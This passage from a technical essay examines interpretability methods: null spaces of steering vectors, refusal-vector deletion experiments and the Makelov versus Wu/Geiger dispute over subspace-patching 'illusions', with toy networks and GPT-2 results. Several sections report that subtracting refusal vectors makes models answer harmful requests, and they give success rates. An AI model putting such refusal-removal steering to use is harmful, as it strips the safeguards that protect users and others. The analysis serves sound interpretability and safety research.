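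One result suggests that the scores were too insensitive even for that. In the three-trait version, Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered with $v_\perp$ alone. A null vector should have no effect on its own, and a random vector should have little effect on a specific trait. Yet steering with $v_\perp$ alone produced 96% to 102% of the steering vector's score. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the values above 100% to scores close to the top of the scale. If a random vector scores as well as the steering vector, the score cannot distinguish steering from no steering, so a small $d$ is not evidence of equivalence. A comparison with unsteered text would show how much room the score had to rise.

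The size of $d$ should also be compared with the size of the steering effect. If steering raises a trait score by 0.3 standard deviations, a difference of 0.2 is two thirds of the effect. The three-trait version predicts a $d$ below 0.2 for equivalent vectors. When it repeated the test with other topics, genres and safety-related prompts alongside the standard ones, $d$ ranged from 0.21 to 0.63 across 24 conditions, so none met this criterion.

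The paper supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws, though still a useful one. If any fixed direction were exactly null, a steering vector would be non-identifiable. Even without such a direction, a coarse measure of style cannot single out a steering vector, because vectors with quite different effects on the logits can get the same score. These experiments don't measure how much of a typical steering vector the model ignores.

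### Eight hundred perpendicular code vectors

A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, which has a 2,048-dimensional residual stream, found hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors with similar effects. The first vector, of length 7, made the model answer in Python when added at layer 8. The experiment then used gradient descent to find more vectors that produced similar activations at layer 16, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. The search yielded 1,558 vectors before their lengths started to fall to zero. Most of the first 800 or so made the model write code, and the effect carried over to prompts not used in the search. Many later vectors instead made it refuse, or comply with a request that it would normally refuse.

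Perhaps all these vectors contain the same effective part $e$ and differ only in parts that the model ignores. Bessel's inequality limits how far this explanation can go. For mutually perpendicular unit vectors $\hat u_1, \dots, \hat u_k$ and any vector $e$,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} (\hat u_i^\top e)^2 \le \lVert e\rVert^2,$$

because the left side is the squared length of $e$'s projection onto the space that the unit vectors span. Now let each steering vector $v_i$ have length $R$ and consist of $e$, with length $r$, plus an ignored part perpendicular to $e$. Then $v_i^\top e = r^2$, and dividing by $R$ gives $\hat u_i^\top e = r^2/R$. Substituting this into the inequality gives $k r^4/R^2 \le r^2$, or

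$$R \ge \sqrt{k}\; r .$$

If 800 mutually perpendicular vectors share a part, each must be at least 28 times as long as that part. The later code vectors were about 20 long, so the shared part could be at most 0.71 long. The model could then use at most 0.13% of each vector's squared length, and 1% of the original vector's. If each vector instead had a cosine of 0.3 with a shared effective direction, at most 11 could be mutually perpendicular.

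The bound permits this explanation, and the growth in length from 7 to 20 supports it, since a search that has to avoid earlier vectors would need increasingly long vectors to include the same effective part. In GPT-2, steps in uniformly random directions have much less effect than random steps drawn to match the covariance of real activations, which is some independent evidence that models respond only weakly to some directions.

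But if only the component along $e$ matters, as this explanation implies, some random vectors should also make the model write code. The component of a random vector of length 20 along a fixed direction in 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.44, so about one such vector in 18 would have a component of at least 0.71 along $e$. This prediction would be easy to test.

Averages are a bigger problem for the idea that every vector contains $e$. Averaging the first two vectors gave a mixture of code and refusals, averaging three gave no code, and averaging 20 gave an ordinary refusal. If every vector contained $e$, the average would contain it at full length while the ignored parts largely canceled, so it should work at least as well as any single vector. The averages produced code again when scaled back up to the length of the individual vectors, and a single code vector stopped working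 when shrunk from length 20 to length 7.

The effect therefore depended on the total length of the added vector, as we would expect if many directions each have an effect and the response is nonlinear. Suppose, for example, that the push towards code is the squared length of the added vector's component in some 800-dimensional subspace, and that the model writes code when the push exceeds 300.

| Added vector | Length | Push towards code | Code? |
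|---|---|---|---|
| One of 800 perpendicular vectors | 20 | 400 | yes |
| The same vector, shrunk | 7 | 49 | no |
| Average of two | 14.1 | 200 | no |
| Average of 20 | 4.5 | 20 | no |
| Average of 20, scaled back up | 20 | 400 | yes |

The rule is invented, and it doesn't explain why the original vector worked at length 7. To fit the rule, that vector would have to lie along a more sensitive direction. A gradual threshold would also fit the mixed results for the average of two vectors better than a sharp one. Still, the rule reproduces the main pattern without assuming that any part of any vector has no effect. Each code vector may still contain parts that have no effect, but a shared effective part with a linear effect cannot explain the results for the averages.

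A shared part is much more plausible for smaller sets of perpendicular vectors. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No two had a cosine above 0.086, but steering for one trait also changed behaviour associated with the others. The paper concludes that different perturbations lead to the same behaviour. However, five exactly perpendicular vectors can share a part with up to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 45%, of each vector's length, so it is quite possible that a common part produces the effect. Steering with the plain average of the five would help test this, because averaging preserves a common part.

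### Deleting most of a steering vector

In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha removed parts of refusal vectors and measured how much of the effect remained. They used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Adding a refusal vector made a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it made the model comply with harmful ones.

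To decide which coordinates to keep, they increased the steering strength from zero to full in ten steps and averaged the gradient of a logit difference over those steps. They then set the coordinates with the smallest average gradients to zero. The logit difference was between the next tokens chosen by the steered and unsteered models. As baselines, they set the same number of coordinates to zero, choosing them either at random or by the smallest values in the steering vector. The table gives the share of harmful requests in the JailbreakBench test set that drew a harmful answer when they subtracted a difference-of-means vector. Without steering, the share was 4% or less in every model.

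| Model | Full vector | Coordinates deleted | Kept by gradient | Kept by size | Kept at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80% | 83.7% | 77% | 61% | 12% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 96.2% | 83% | 67% | 22% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 83% | 87.8% | 80% | 78% | 50% |

Cheng and colleagues chose the coordinates partly with prompts from this test set, but the results also held on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests they had not used. Deleting the same coordinates lowered the share of harmful answers on StrongReject by 2 to 5 percentage points.

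These percentages count coordinates, so they can exaggerate how much of the vector was removed. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution, the smallest 80% contain only about 35% of the squared length, and deleting them leaves a vector with a cosine of 0.81 to the original. The gradient-based deletions are stronger evidence that the model uses only part of the vector, because they do not favour keeping large coordinates. If the 3.8% of coordinates kept in Llama were of typical size, the remaining vector would have a cosine of only about 0.2 to the original.

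The measure of success also has a ceiling. Deleting coordinates at random had little effect until about 40% of them were gone, even though deleting 40% removes, on average, 40% of the vector's first-order effect on anything. If the model still complies as often as before, the full vector must have been stronger than necessary. Running the full vector at lower strengths would show how much of the apparent redundancy comes from this excess strength.

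More importantly, the deleted coordinates did have effects. With only nine of its 3,072 coordinates left, Llama's vector still produced harmful answers to 76% of the JailbreakBench requests, but it rarely caused refusals. The model answered 95.5% of harmless requests with the nine-coordinate vector, compared with 3% with the full vector.

The deletions also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Cheng and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words that actually follow.

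| Model | No steering | Full vector | After the deletion in the first table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 12.84 | 17.63 | 20.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.99 | 15.79 | 17.85 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 9.45 | 11.45 | 13.17 |

Cheng and colleagues deleted part of the steering vector, and the shorter vector raised perplexity more than the full one did. The deleted part therefore affected the model's output, and some of it had apparently been offsetting side effects of the part they kept.

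### Different vectors through the same connections

Cheng and colleagues also compared difference-of-means vectors with vectors trained with two methods. One maximised the probability of responses that showed the desired behaviour, and the other favoured those responses over undesired ones. In Gemma and Llama, the vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but all were effective.

To see how each vector worked, they ranked the connections between model components by how much of the steering effect passed through them. About 10% of the connections recovered 85% of the effect on the logit difference. The important connections for different vectors overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and a set found with one vector also recovered most of the effect of another. Random sets twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

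This is much better evidence that different vectors can work in similar ways than similar trait scores are. It does not show that the vectors differ only in parts the model ignores. A connection between two components carries a whole vector, so two steering vectors could use the same connection through different directions.

To block the steering vector's influence through attention queries and keys, Cheng and colleagues recorded each model's attention weights without steering and then forced the steered model to use them. This lowered steering success by only 8.8% on average. Preventing the vector from affecting the values, the information that attention moves between tokens, lowered success by 64%.

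The query matrices could still respond strongly to the refusal vector, but their response had little effect on refusal. A component that only the query and key matrices read could therefore be unnecessary for refusal without being in their null spaces.

### Projecting a vector onto what a reader uses

Attention scores matter much more when the steering vector is added to the queries themselves. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this kind of steering, where the null space has a simple exact form. A head scores token $j$ by the dot product of a query $q$ with the token's key $k_j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension $d'$. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the difference between the scores of tokens $i$ and $j$ by

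$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d'}}\; r^\top (k_i - k_j).$$

The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so a component of $r$ perpendicular to every difference between keys has no effect on the attention weights. The head uses the query only to compute these scores, so this component is causally disconnected for that set of keys.

Luo and colleagues collected keys from ordinary reasoning and instruction-following tasks, found the directions along which the keys varied most, and removed those directions from $r$. Removing enough of them to cover only 20% of the keys' variance eliminated most of the effect on truthfulness. The keys' variance is a reasonable guide to what the model reads, because the head multiplies the query by the keys. Venkatesh and Kurapath's estimate instead used the variance of the activations being read, which doesn't show which directions the model reads.

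Removing those directions also restored performance on other tasks, so the same directions caused much of both the benefit and the damage. Luo and colleagues got a better trade-off with SKOP, a method that removes less. On ordinary tasks, a head usually gives most of its attention to a few tokens. In contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of the attention. SKOP removes the components of $r$ that most strongly shift attention from these tokens to the rest, and only in the heads most prone to such shifts. It kept over 95% of the steering effect and reduced the performance loss on other tasks by a factor of five to seven.

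On its own, the component that SKOP keeps produced 88% of the full vector's gain. The component that it removes could also steer the model once it was scaled up. A null-space component would have had no effect at any length, so the heads do read the removed component, although it was mostly not needed for the behaviour.

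## How can a patch succeed through directions the model does not use?

Subspace patching uses a vector first to measure how far apart two inputs' activations are along the vector, and then to move one of them by that distance. A null-space component can add to the measured distance even though moving along it has no effect on the output. If the rest of the vector points along a dormant direction, the patch moves the activation along that direction by an amount that comes entirely from the null-space component. The output may then change as the researcher predicted, although the model normally uses neither part of the vector.

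Makelov and colleagues, who described this mechanism, call it an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had developed DAS, the method whose results Makelov and colleagues questioned by using the term.

### Measuring along one direction and moving along another

A patch along $v$ can work only if the inputs differ along $v$ and the model responds to changes along it. A direction that carries a concept through the model meets both conditions. But a mixed direction can also meet them if the inputs differ along one of its components and the model responds to another.

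Let $d$ be a causally disconnected direction along which inputs A and B differ, and let $m$ be a dormant direction, perpendicular to $d$, along which they do not. Both have length 1. Mix them as $v = a\,d + b\,m$, with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, and write $\delta = d^\top(h_A - h_B)$ for the difference along $d$. The distance that the patch measures is

$$v^\top(h_A - h_B) = a\,\delta + b \cdot 0 = a\,\delta,$$

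and the patch therefore adds

$$a\,\delta\,v = a^2\delta\,d + ab\,\delta\,m$$

to B's activation. The rest of the model ignores the movement along $d$. What remains is a movement of $ab\,\delta$ along $m$, which can change the output. An equal mix makes this as large as possible, at $\delta/2$. If the activation is the hidden layer of an MLP with down-projection $W_{\text{out}}$, an equal mix changes the MLP's output by $\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta\,W_{\text{out}}\,m$.

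For example, suppose the activation space is a plane whose horizontal axis is disconnected and whose vertical axis is dormant. Input A has activation $(-1, 0)$ and input B has activation $(1, 0)$. Patching from A into B along the diagonal $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ moves B's activation by $(-1,-1)$, to $(0,-1)$. The patched activation lies entirely on the dormant vertical axis, even though the two inputs differed only along the disconnected horizontal axis.

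Neither part has an effect alone. If $b = 0$, the movement does not change the model's output, and if $a = 0$, there is no difference to transfer. Activations do vary slightly along a real dormant direction, so Makelov and colleagues expect patching it alone to have a weak effect.

Patching the whole plane spanned by $d$ and $m$ doesn't work either, because the activation then moves by $\delta$ along $d$ and not at all along $m$. The effect depends on patching the diagonal $v$ while leaving the perpendicular direction within the plane unchanged. A larger subspace can still produce the effect, as Makelov and colleagues point out, if it consists of $v$ and directions along which the inputs do not differ, since those directions add nothing to the patch.

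Ideally, a patch would succeed if and only if the direction represents the concept in the model's computation. A patch along such a direction can still fail if the model also stores the information elsewhere. The mixed direction shows that a patch can also succeed along a direction that does not represent the concept in the model's computation.

### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a linear network that has one input $x$, three hidden units and one output $y$. The input weights are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the output weights are $(0, 2, 1)$, so

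$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x.$$

The network copies its input. Unit 1 varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, so it is causally disconnected. Unit 2 is always zero but has an output weight of 2, so it is dormant. Unit 3 carries $x$ to the output.

Now patch from an input $x'$ into an input $x$ along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two hidden states have projections $x'/\sqrt{2}$ and $x/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying the difference between these by $v$ gives a movement of $\tfrac{x'-x}{2}\,(1,1,0)$, so

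$$h^{\text{patched}} = \left(\frac{x+x'}{2},\ \frac{x'-x}{2},\ x\right), \qquad y = 2\cdot\frac{x'-x}{2} + x = x'.$$

Patching unit 3 instead gives the hidden state $(x, 0, x')$ and the same output, $x'$. The outputs match exactly because the first patch adds half of the difference between $x$ and $x'$ to unit 2, and the weight of 2 on that unit doubles it to the full difference. With a weight of 1, the first patch's output would be halfway between $x$ and $x'$.

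The table shows what happens with $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$.

| What we patch | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| the direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| units 1 and 2 together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

When we patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, unit 3 still holds the old input and contributes 1 to the output. Unit 2, which normally contributes nothing, contributes the other 4. Patching along $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ changes the output by −4, and the two effects cancel when we patch units 1 and 2 together.

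In this network, the suspicious patch and the good one both create states that no input produces, so leaving the set of natural states does not distinguish them. No input produces $(3, 2, 1)$ because unit 2 is never 2, and none produces $(1, 0, 5)$ because units 1 and 3 always agree.

### The row-space test

Makelov and colleagues propose a test for directions in an MLP's hidden layer. They split the direction into $v_{\text{null}}$ and $v_{\text{row}}$ for the down-projection and patch along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone. If the effect disappears, the null-space component supplied the difference between the inputs, and the row-space component was dormant. If the effect survives, that is evidence against the illusion. They also compare how widely natural activations spread along each component. In GPT-2 Small, patching along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone removed most of the effect of a direction that DAS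 had found in one MLP.

The algebra in Wu and colleagues' reply shows what the test measures. Write $\Delta = h_A - h_B$. A patch along $v$ changes the output of a reader $W$ by

$$(v_{\text{null}}^\top\Delta)\,W v_{\text{row}} + (v_{\text{row}}^\top\Delta)\,W v_{\text{row}}.$$

The other two terms contain $Wv_{\text{null}}$, so they are zero. Patching along $v_{\text{row}}$ alone keeps only the second term, so the share of the effect that remains is $v_{\text{row}}^\top\Delta \,/\, v^\top\Delta$, the row-space component's share of the measured distance.

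Wu and colleagues then apply the test to unit 3 of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the genuine carrier of $x$. For the output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, unit 3 splits into

$$(0,0,1) = (0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2) + (0,\ -0.4,\ 0.8),$$

with the row-space component first. For the inputs 1 and 5, $\Delta = (4, 0, 4)$. The measured distance along unit 3 is 4, of which the row-space component supplies 0.8. Patching along that component alone moves the hidden state by $0.8 \times (0, 0.4, 0.2)$, or $(0, 0.32, 0.16)$, and raises the output from 1 to 1.8. The full patch raised it to 5, so only 20% of the effect survives. By this test, the genuine direction is an illusion.

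The arithmetic is correct, but Wu and colleagues do not repeat the calculation for the supposedly illusory direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. Its row-space component is about $(0, 0.57, 0.28)$, and patching along that component gives an output of 2.6, which is 40% of the full effect. The supposedly illusory direction therefore does better on this test than the genuine one.

### Rescaling the row-space component

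These percentages depend on the length of $v_{\text{row}}$ because the patching formula assumes a vector of length 1. With a vector of length $\ell$, the patch moves the activation only $\ell^2$ of the way to the other input's value along that direction. The shares that survived, 0.2 for unit 3 and 0.4 for the mixed direction, are exactly the squared lengths of their row-space components.

To replace the whole projection onto the row-space direction, we have to rescale $v_{\text{row}}$ to length 1. The row-space components of unit 3 and the mixed direction then become the same vector, $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, because the toy's reader has a single row and its row space is a line. Patching along that vector gives an output of 5, so both keep their full effect and the test cannot distinguish them.

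The table adds two directions. When we patch from input 5 into input 1 along any of the four, the output is 5.

| Direction | Patched hidden state | Effect kept, not rescaled | Effect kept, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | (5, 0, 5) | 10% | 100% |
| (0, 0, 1), unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 40% | 100% |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 100% | 100% |

Natural hidden states vary only along $(1,0,1)$, so patching along that direction is the same as patching the whole state. This is the only patch in the table that produces a state the network could reach by itself, yet it gets the worst score without rescaling. The direction with the best score has no null-space component, but patching along it sets the dormant unit to 1.6. Without rescaling, the score in this network is the squared cosine between the direction and the output weights.

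Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the code from Makelov and colleagues rescales both components to length 1, and that this makes the "illusory" effect of unit 3 even larger. They define that effect as the gap between patching along $v$ and patching along $v_{\text{row}}$. In the toy network, rescaling instead shrinks the gap from 80% of the full effect to zero, because the row-space patch goes from 20% to 100%. Wu and colleagues may have put the rescaled components into the first term of the expansion, which does rise from 0.8 to 2 times the difference between the inputs. But that term equals the gap only when the two components add up to $v$, and after rescaling they no longer do.

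The reply's counterexample therefore works against a version of the test that the reply itself says the code did not use. The version in the code has a different fault here, which is that it clears every direction in the table.

The check on how widely activations spread doesn't help, because unit 3 again looks more suspicious than the mixed direction. With both components rescaled to length 1, natural states spread twice as widely along unit 3's null-space component as along its row-space component. For the mixed direction, the ratio is only 1.2.

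### Where one component ends and another begins

The test fails in the toy network because no direction in the row space is dormant. The row space contains only the direction of the output weights, and the hidden state must vary along that direction because the output varies with the input. Unit 2 is dormant, but it does not lie in the row space. The null-space and row-space components of the mixed direction are therefore not units 1 and 2.

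This changes if we group the units differently. Makelov and colleagues state in the conference version of their paper that they treat the hidden layer as a single component. Suppose instead that units 1 and 2 form an MLP, and that unit 3 is the residual stream passing around it. The MLP's state is $(x, 0)$ and its output weights are $(0, 2)$, so the MLP adds zero to the output for every input.

In the two-unit MLP, the mixed direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, and its row-space component points along unit 2. Natural inputs never differ along unit 2, so patching along that component does nothing, with or without rescaling. Unit 3 is now a separate component with an output weight of 1 and no null space, so it keeps its full effect. The test gives the mixed direction 0% and unit 3 100%, as Makelov and colleagues intended. Patching the MLP's whole state also has no effect, as expected, since the MLP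 contributes nothing.

The weights, the patch and the output are the same as before, but changing the grouping has changed the null space of the output weights. It now contains only the direction of unit 1, whereas before it also included a combination of units 2 and 3 that cancelled.

A real MLP is more like the second grouping. The down-projection in GPT-2 Small has 768 rows, so its row space can include directions along which a particular pair of inputs does not differ. The toy counterexample therefore shows that the test's result depends on which numbers we count as one activation, but not that the test fails on MLPs.

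### Rotating the basis

Makelov and colleagues raise a related problem themselves. They replace the three axes of the toy's hidden layer with

$$\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \frac{(-1,1,-2)}{\sqrt{6}}, \qquad \frac{(-1,1,1)}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

This is a rotation, so every patch has the same result as before. In the new coordinates, the hidden state is about $(0.71x,\ -1.22x,\ 0)$ and the output weights are about $(1.41,\ 0,\ 1.73)$. The supposedly illusory direction is now the first axis, and it carries $x$ to the output. The second axis varies with the input but has zero weight, so it is disconnected. The third is always zero but has a nonzero weight, so it is dormant.

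Unit 3's new coordinates are $(0, -0.82, 0.58)$, so it is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes. The patched states show that the two directions have swapped roles.

| Hidden state | Original coordinates | Rotated coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | (0.71, −1.22, 0) |
| input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | (3.54, −6.12, 0) |
| patched along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | (3.54, −1.22, 0) |
| patched along unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | (0.71, −4.49, 2.31) |

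In the original coordinates, the patch along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ switches on a dormant unit. In the rotated coordinates, the same patch replaces a single coordinate with its value from the other input, while the patch along unit 3 switches on a dormant coordinate. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either description.

Makelov and colleagues accept this and call the distinction in the toy example artificial. In real models, they argue, a similar rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP's hidden layer and the residual stream. They consider the boundaries between components meaningful because different components seem to do different things. Attention heads do most of the manipulation of text in the prompt, while studies have linked MLPs to recalling facts and common word pairs. They write that calling the MLP direction illusory would be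 much harder to defend if we were free to rotate across these boundaries.

The algebra allows such a rotation because an MLP's output is linear in its hidden activations. We could stack the 3,072 hidden activations of a GPT-2 Small MLP and the 768 residual-stream values into one vector, rotate that vector, and adjust the matrix applied to it. The case for treating components separately is therefore empirical. Evidence that heads and MLPs usually specialise supports it, but doesn't rule out a computation that runs through both.

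### The dispute over the word "illusion"

An illusion would have to contradict the true explanation of a model's behaviour, and Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of that explanation. They also describe a rival reading of their results, in which an MLP that contributes nothing overall might contain two directions that both carry the concept but have opposite effects. In the toy network, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ are such a pair. The patch would then change one direction and leave the other alone, which patching the whole MLP cannot do. Similar cancellation occurs among attention heads, some of which work against others.

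They give three reasons to prefer the simpler view that the MLP is not involved:

- The mixed direction exists because of what the residual stream carries. What the MLP has learned hardly matters, and they found such a direction even after substituting random MLP weights.
- Strong features that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common.
- Most tasks seem to depend on a small number of components, but the mechanism predicts a direction like this in every MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all those MLPs took part.

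The argument about exact cancellation is the weakest, because the sum and difference of any disconnected direction and any dormant one cancel automatically, without training having to produce a coincidence. The argument from random weights is better. If the pair exists whatever the MLP has learned, finding it gives almost no evidence about what the MLP does.

Wu and colleagues start from the activations that inputs can produce, which in the toy network form the line through $(1, 0, 1)$. They see no reason for these activations to avoid the null space of whatever reads them. Earlier parts of the network determine how activations vary, later parts determine which directions are read, and the two need not match. A faithful direction can therefore have a large null-space component, as unit 3 does. Wu and colleagues agree that mixed directions will be common in MLPs, but regard them as facts about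 the geometry of representations that a good method should find. They think a well-supported example in a language model would be interesting evidence of hidden causal structure.

They add that patches always operate on the set of activations that inputs produce. The values a patch copies do come from that set, but the states it creates may lie outside it. In the toy network, neither $(3,2,1)$ nor $(1,0,5)$ lies on the line.

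They also argue that one network can implement the same algorithm in more than one way. If we rotate only units 1 and 2, using the sum and difference directions as axes, the network computes $x - x + x$. We can then identify the variable $x$ with either of the two positive terms. Their theory of causal abstraction compares a network with a simpler algorithm by intervening on both. It tests only whether the two respond alike to a chosen set of interventions, so it does not determine which term is the correct choice. More interventions can narrow the options, but Wu and colleagues expect several correct descriptions to remain when the network is complex and the algorithm is simple.

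The two sides are largely answering different questions. Wu and colleagues ask whether we can control the output through a direction as if it held the variable. In the toy network we can, and that control is real. Makelov and colleagues ask whether the model uses the direction when nobody intervenes. If we treat units 1 and 2 as an MLP, it doesn't, because the MLP adds zero for every input. A successful patch therefore shows that we can control the output through a direction, but not that the model normally uses it.

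Geiger, who led the work on DAS and co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the original paper's conference version, which keeps the word "illusion". But in an appendix caption of that version, Makelov and colleagues write that once they allow patches along arbitrary directions, they are "forced to consider" the rotated toy network analytically identical to the original.

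## Does this happen in real language models?

Makelov and colleagues found the dormant-pathway effect in two GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Small, patching one direction in an MLP nearly halved the log odds of the right answer, although patching the whole MLP slightly raised them. In GPT-2 XL, similar patches changed which fact the model produced. The GPT-2 Small result is well controlled, but the GPT-2 XL result is weaker evidence about what DAS finds in normal use, because the experiment fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

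### How GPT-2 Small picks a name

The first experiment uses indirect object identification, a task in which the right answer is always the name that has appeared only once. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John hands something over, the model should answer "Mary".

Wang and colleagues (2023) had already identified the attention heads GPT-2 Small uses for this. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, the S-Inhibition heads, write a signal into the residual stream at the last token. The main part of the signal depends on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. A later group, the name movers, use the signal in their queries to attend to the other name, which they copy to the output. Three name movers in layers 9 and 10 do most of the copying. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP, which sits between the two groups.

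Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal by patching between prompts that differ only in the order of the names. One prompt begins with "Mary and John" and the other with "John and Mary". In both, John gives away a book, so the right answer is "Mary". If a patch successfully transfers the position signal from the first prompt to the second, the name movers should attend to the wrong name and the model should answer "John".

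They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden layer of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. They trained on several hundred pairs of prompts built from two sentence templates. The test prompts used a third template, with names, objects and places that were not in the training prompts.

### The fractional logit difference decrease

The main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

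$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{logit difference before the patch}}.$$

An FLDD of 0% means that the patch didn't change the relative probability of the two names, and 100% means that it made them equally likely. Above 100%, the wrong name is more likely than the right one. Below 0%, the patch made the right name more likely relative to the wrong one. The reported figures are averages over prompts.

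The table gives the results for the MLP. The third column converts each FLDD into odds for a prompt with a logit difference of 3.5, which is about average. The last column is interchange accuracy, the share of patches that flipped the prediction to the wrong name.

| Patched in the layer 8 MLP | FLDD | Odds of the right name | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 33 to 1 | – |
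| whole hidden layer | −8% | 44 to 1 | 0.0% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 6 to 1 | 4.2% |
| its row-space component | 13.5% | 21 to 1 | 0.2% |
| its null-space component | 0% | 33 to 1 | 0.0% |

The null-space component must score 0% on its own, because the down-projection maps it to zero. But removing it from the direction cuts the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%, so it must have supplied most of the distance between the two prompts along that direction.

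We can estimate how much each component contributed to the measured distance. The null-space component has a length of about 0.65 and the row-space component about 0.75, close to the equal mix that makes the effect strongest. We assume that the logit difference responds in proportion to the size of the patch, and that the code rescales the row-space component to length 1, as Wu and colleagues report. The row-space component then supplied about 16% of the distance and the null-space component about 84%. Without the rescaling, the row-space component would have supplied 29% and the null-space component 71%.

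The rescaled test cleared every direction in the toy network, but it fails this one.

Makelov and colleagues also measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the direction that most affects the name movers. Normally this contribution depends only weakly on the order of the names. After the patch, the dependence is strong and reversed, so the patch makes the MLP produce a signal that it does not produce on its own.

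### Is 4.2% a failure to find anything?

Wu and colleagues think the MLP result shows very little. They judge a direction by its interchange accuracy, and 4.2% is tiny for a model that gets about 91% of these prompts right. In their own work on the language model Alpaca, DAS reached about 85%. They read 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure". When they repeated the experiment, they got 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, which agrees with the original figures.

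They also argue that FLDD can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the log odds fall by half, so FLDD is about 50% even though the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

The arithmetic is right, but GPT-2 Small is far from that situation on this task. The right name outscores the wrong one in about 99% of test prompts, usually by a wide margin. If the two names were the only options, the patch would lower the probability of the right one from 0.97 to about 0.87 on a typical prompt. A few prompts with a logit difference near zero could still distort FLDD, because it averages a ratio. Reporting the average change in the logit difference as well would show whether this happens.

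Makelov and colleagues had already defended their choice of measure. They would not expect a patch to any single component to flip the answer, because four heads write the position signal and three heads do most of the reading. Three components with an FLDD of 46.7% each would be enough to flip it if their effects added up.

Wu and colleagues' own experiments support this defence. They trained a DAS direction on each layer 8 attention head separately, and every head scored 0%. Heads 6 and 10 belong to the S-Inhibition group, and leaving them out of a combined patch lowered its accuracy more than leaving out any others. Even together, these two heads scored less than 20%. So a component can carry part of the signal and still have an interchange accuracy of zero, and we can't tell from the 4.2% whether the MLP direction matters.

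Still, a researcher who followed Wu and colleagues' standard would have discarded the MLP direction and kept the one in the residual stream. Both groups think the MLP normally plays little or no part in passing on the position of the names. The experiment shows that DAS can find a direction with a sizeable effect in such a component, and that someone who measures effects in log odds could mistake it for part of the mechanism.

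In plots of the prompts along each component, Makelov and colleagues observed that the two name orders are much further apart along the null-space component than along the row-space component. Wu and colleagues also object to this evidence, because activations can correlate strongly with a concept without affecting the output, so such plots can't support causal claims. That is true of the plots alone, but the case against the MLP direction also relies on the patches in the table, which are interventions.

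### The direction in the residual stream

Makelov and colleagues ran the same tests on the residual-stream direction and added a second direction, computed without DAS. For each of the three name mover heads, they took the gradient of the difference between its attention scores for the two names, with respect to the residual stream after layer 8, then averaged the gradients over prompts and heads. A small step along this averaged gradient shifts the heads' attention between the names more than an equal step in any other direction.

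| Patched in the residual stream after layer 8 | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| its row-space component | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| its null-space component | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| its row-space component | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| its null-space component | 2.2% | 0.0% |

"Null" has a narrower meaning in this table than in the previous one. Each direction's null-space component is the part that the query matrices of the three name movers map to zero. Other heads can still respond to it, which is presumably why the DAS direction's null-space component scores 13.9% instead of zero. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the DAS direction beats the gradient direction because it can also work through other heads. Wang and colleagues identified backup name movers that behave much like the main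 three.

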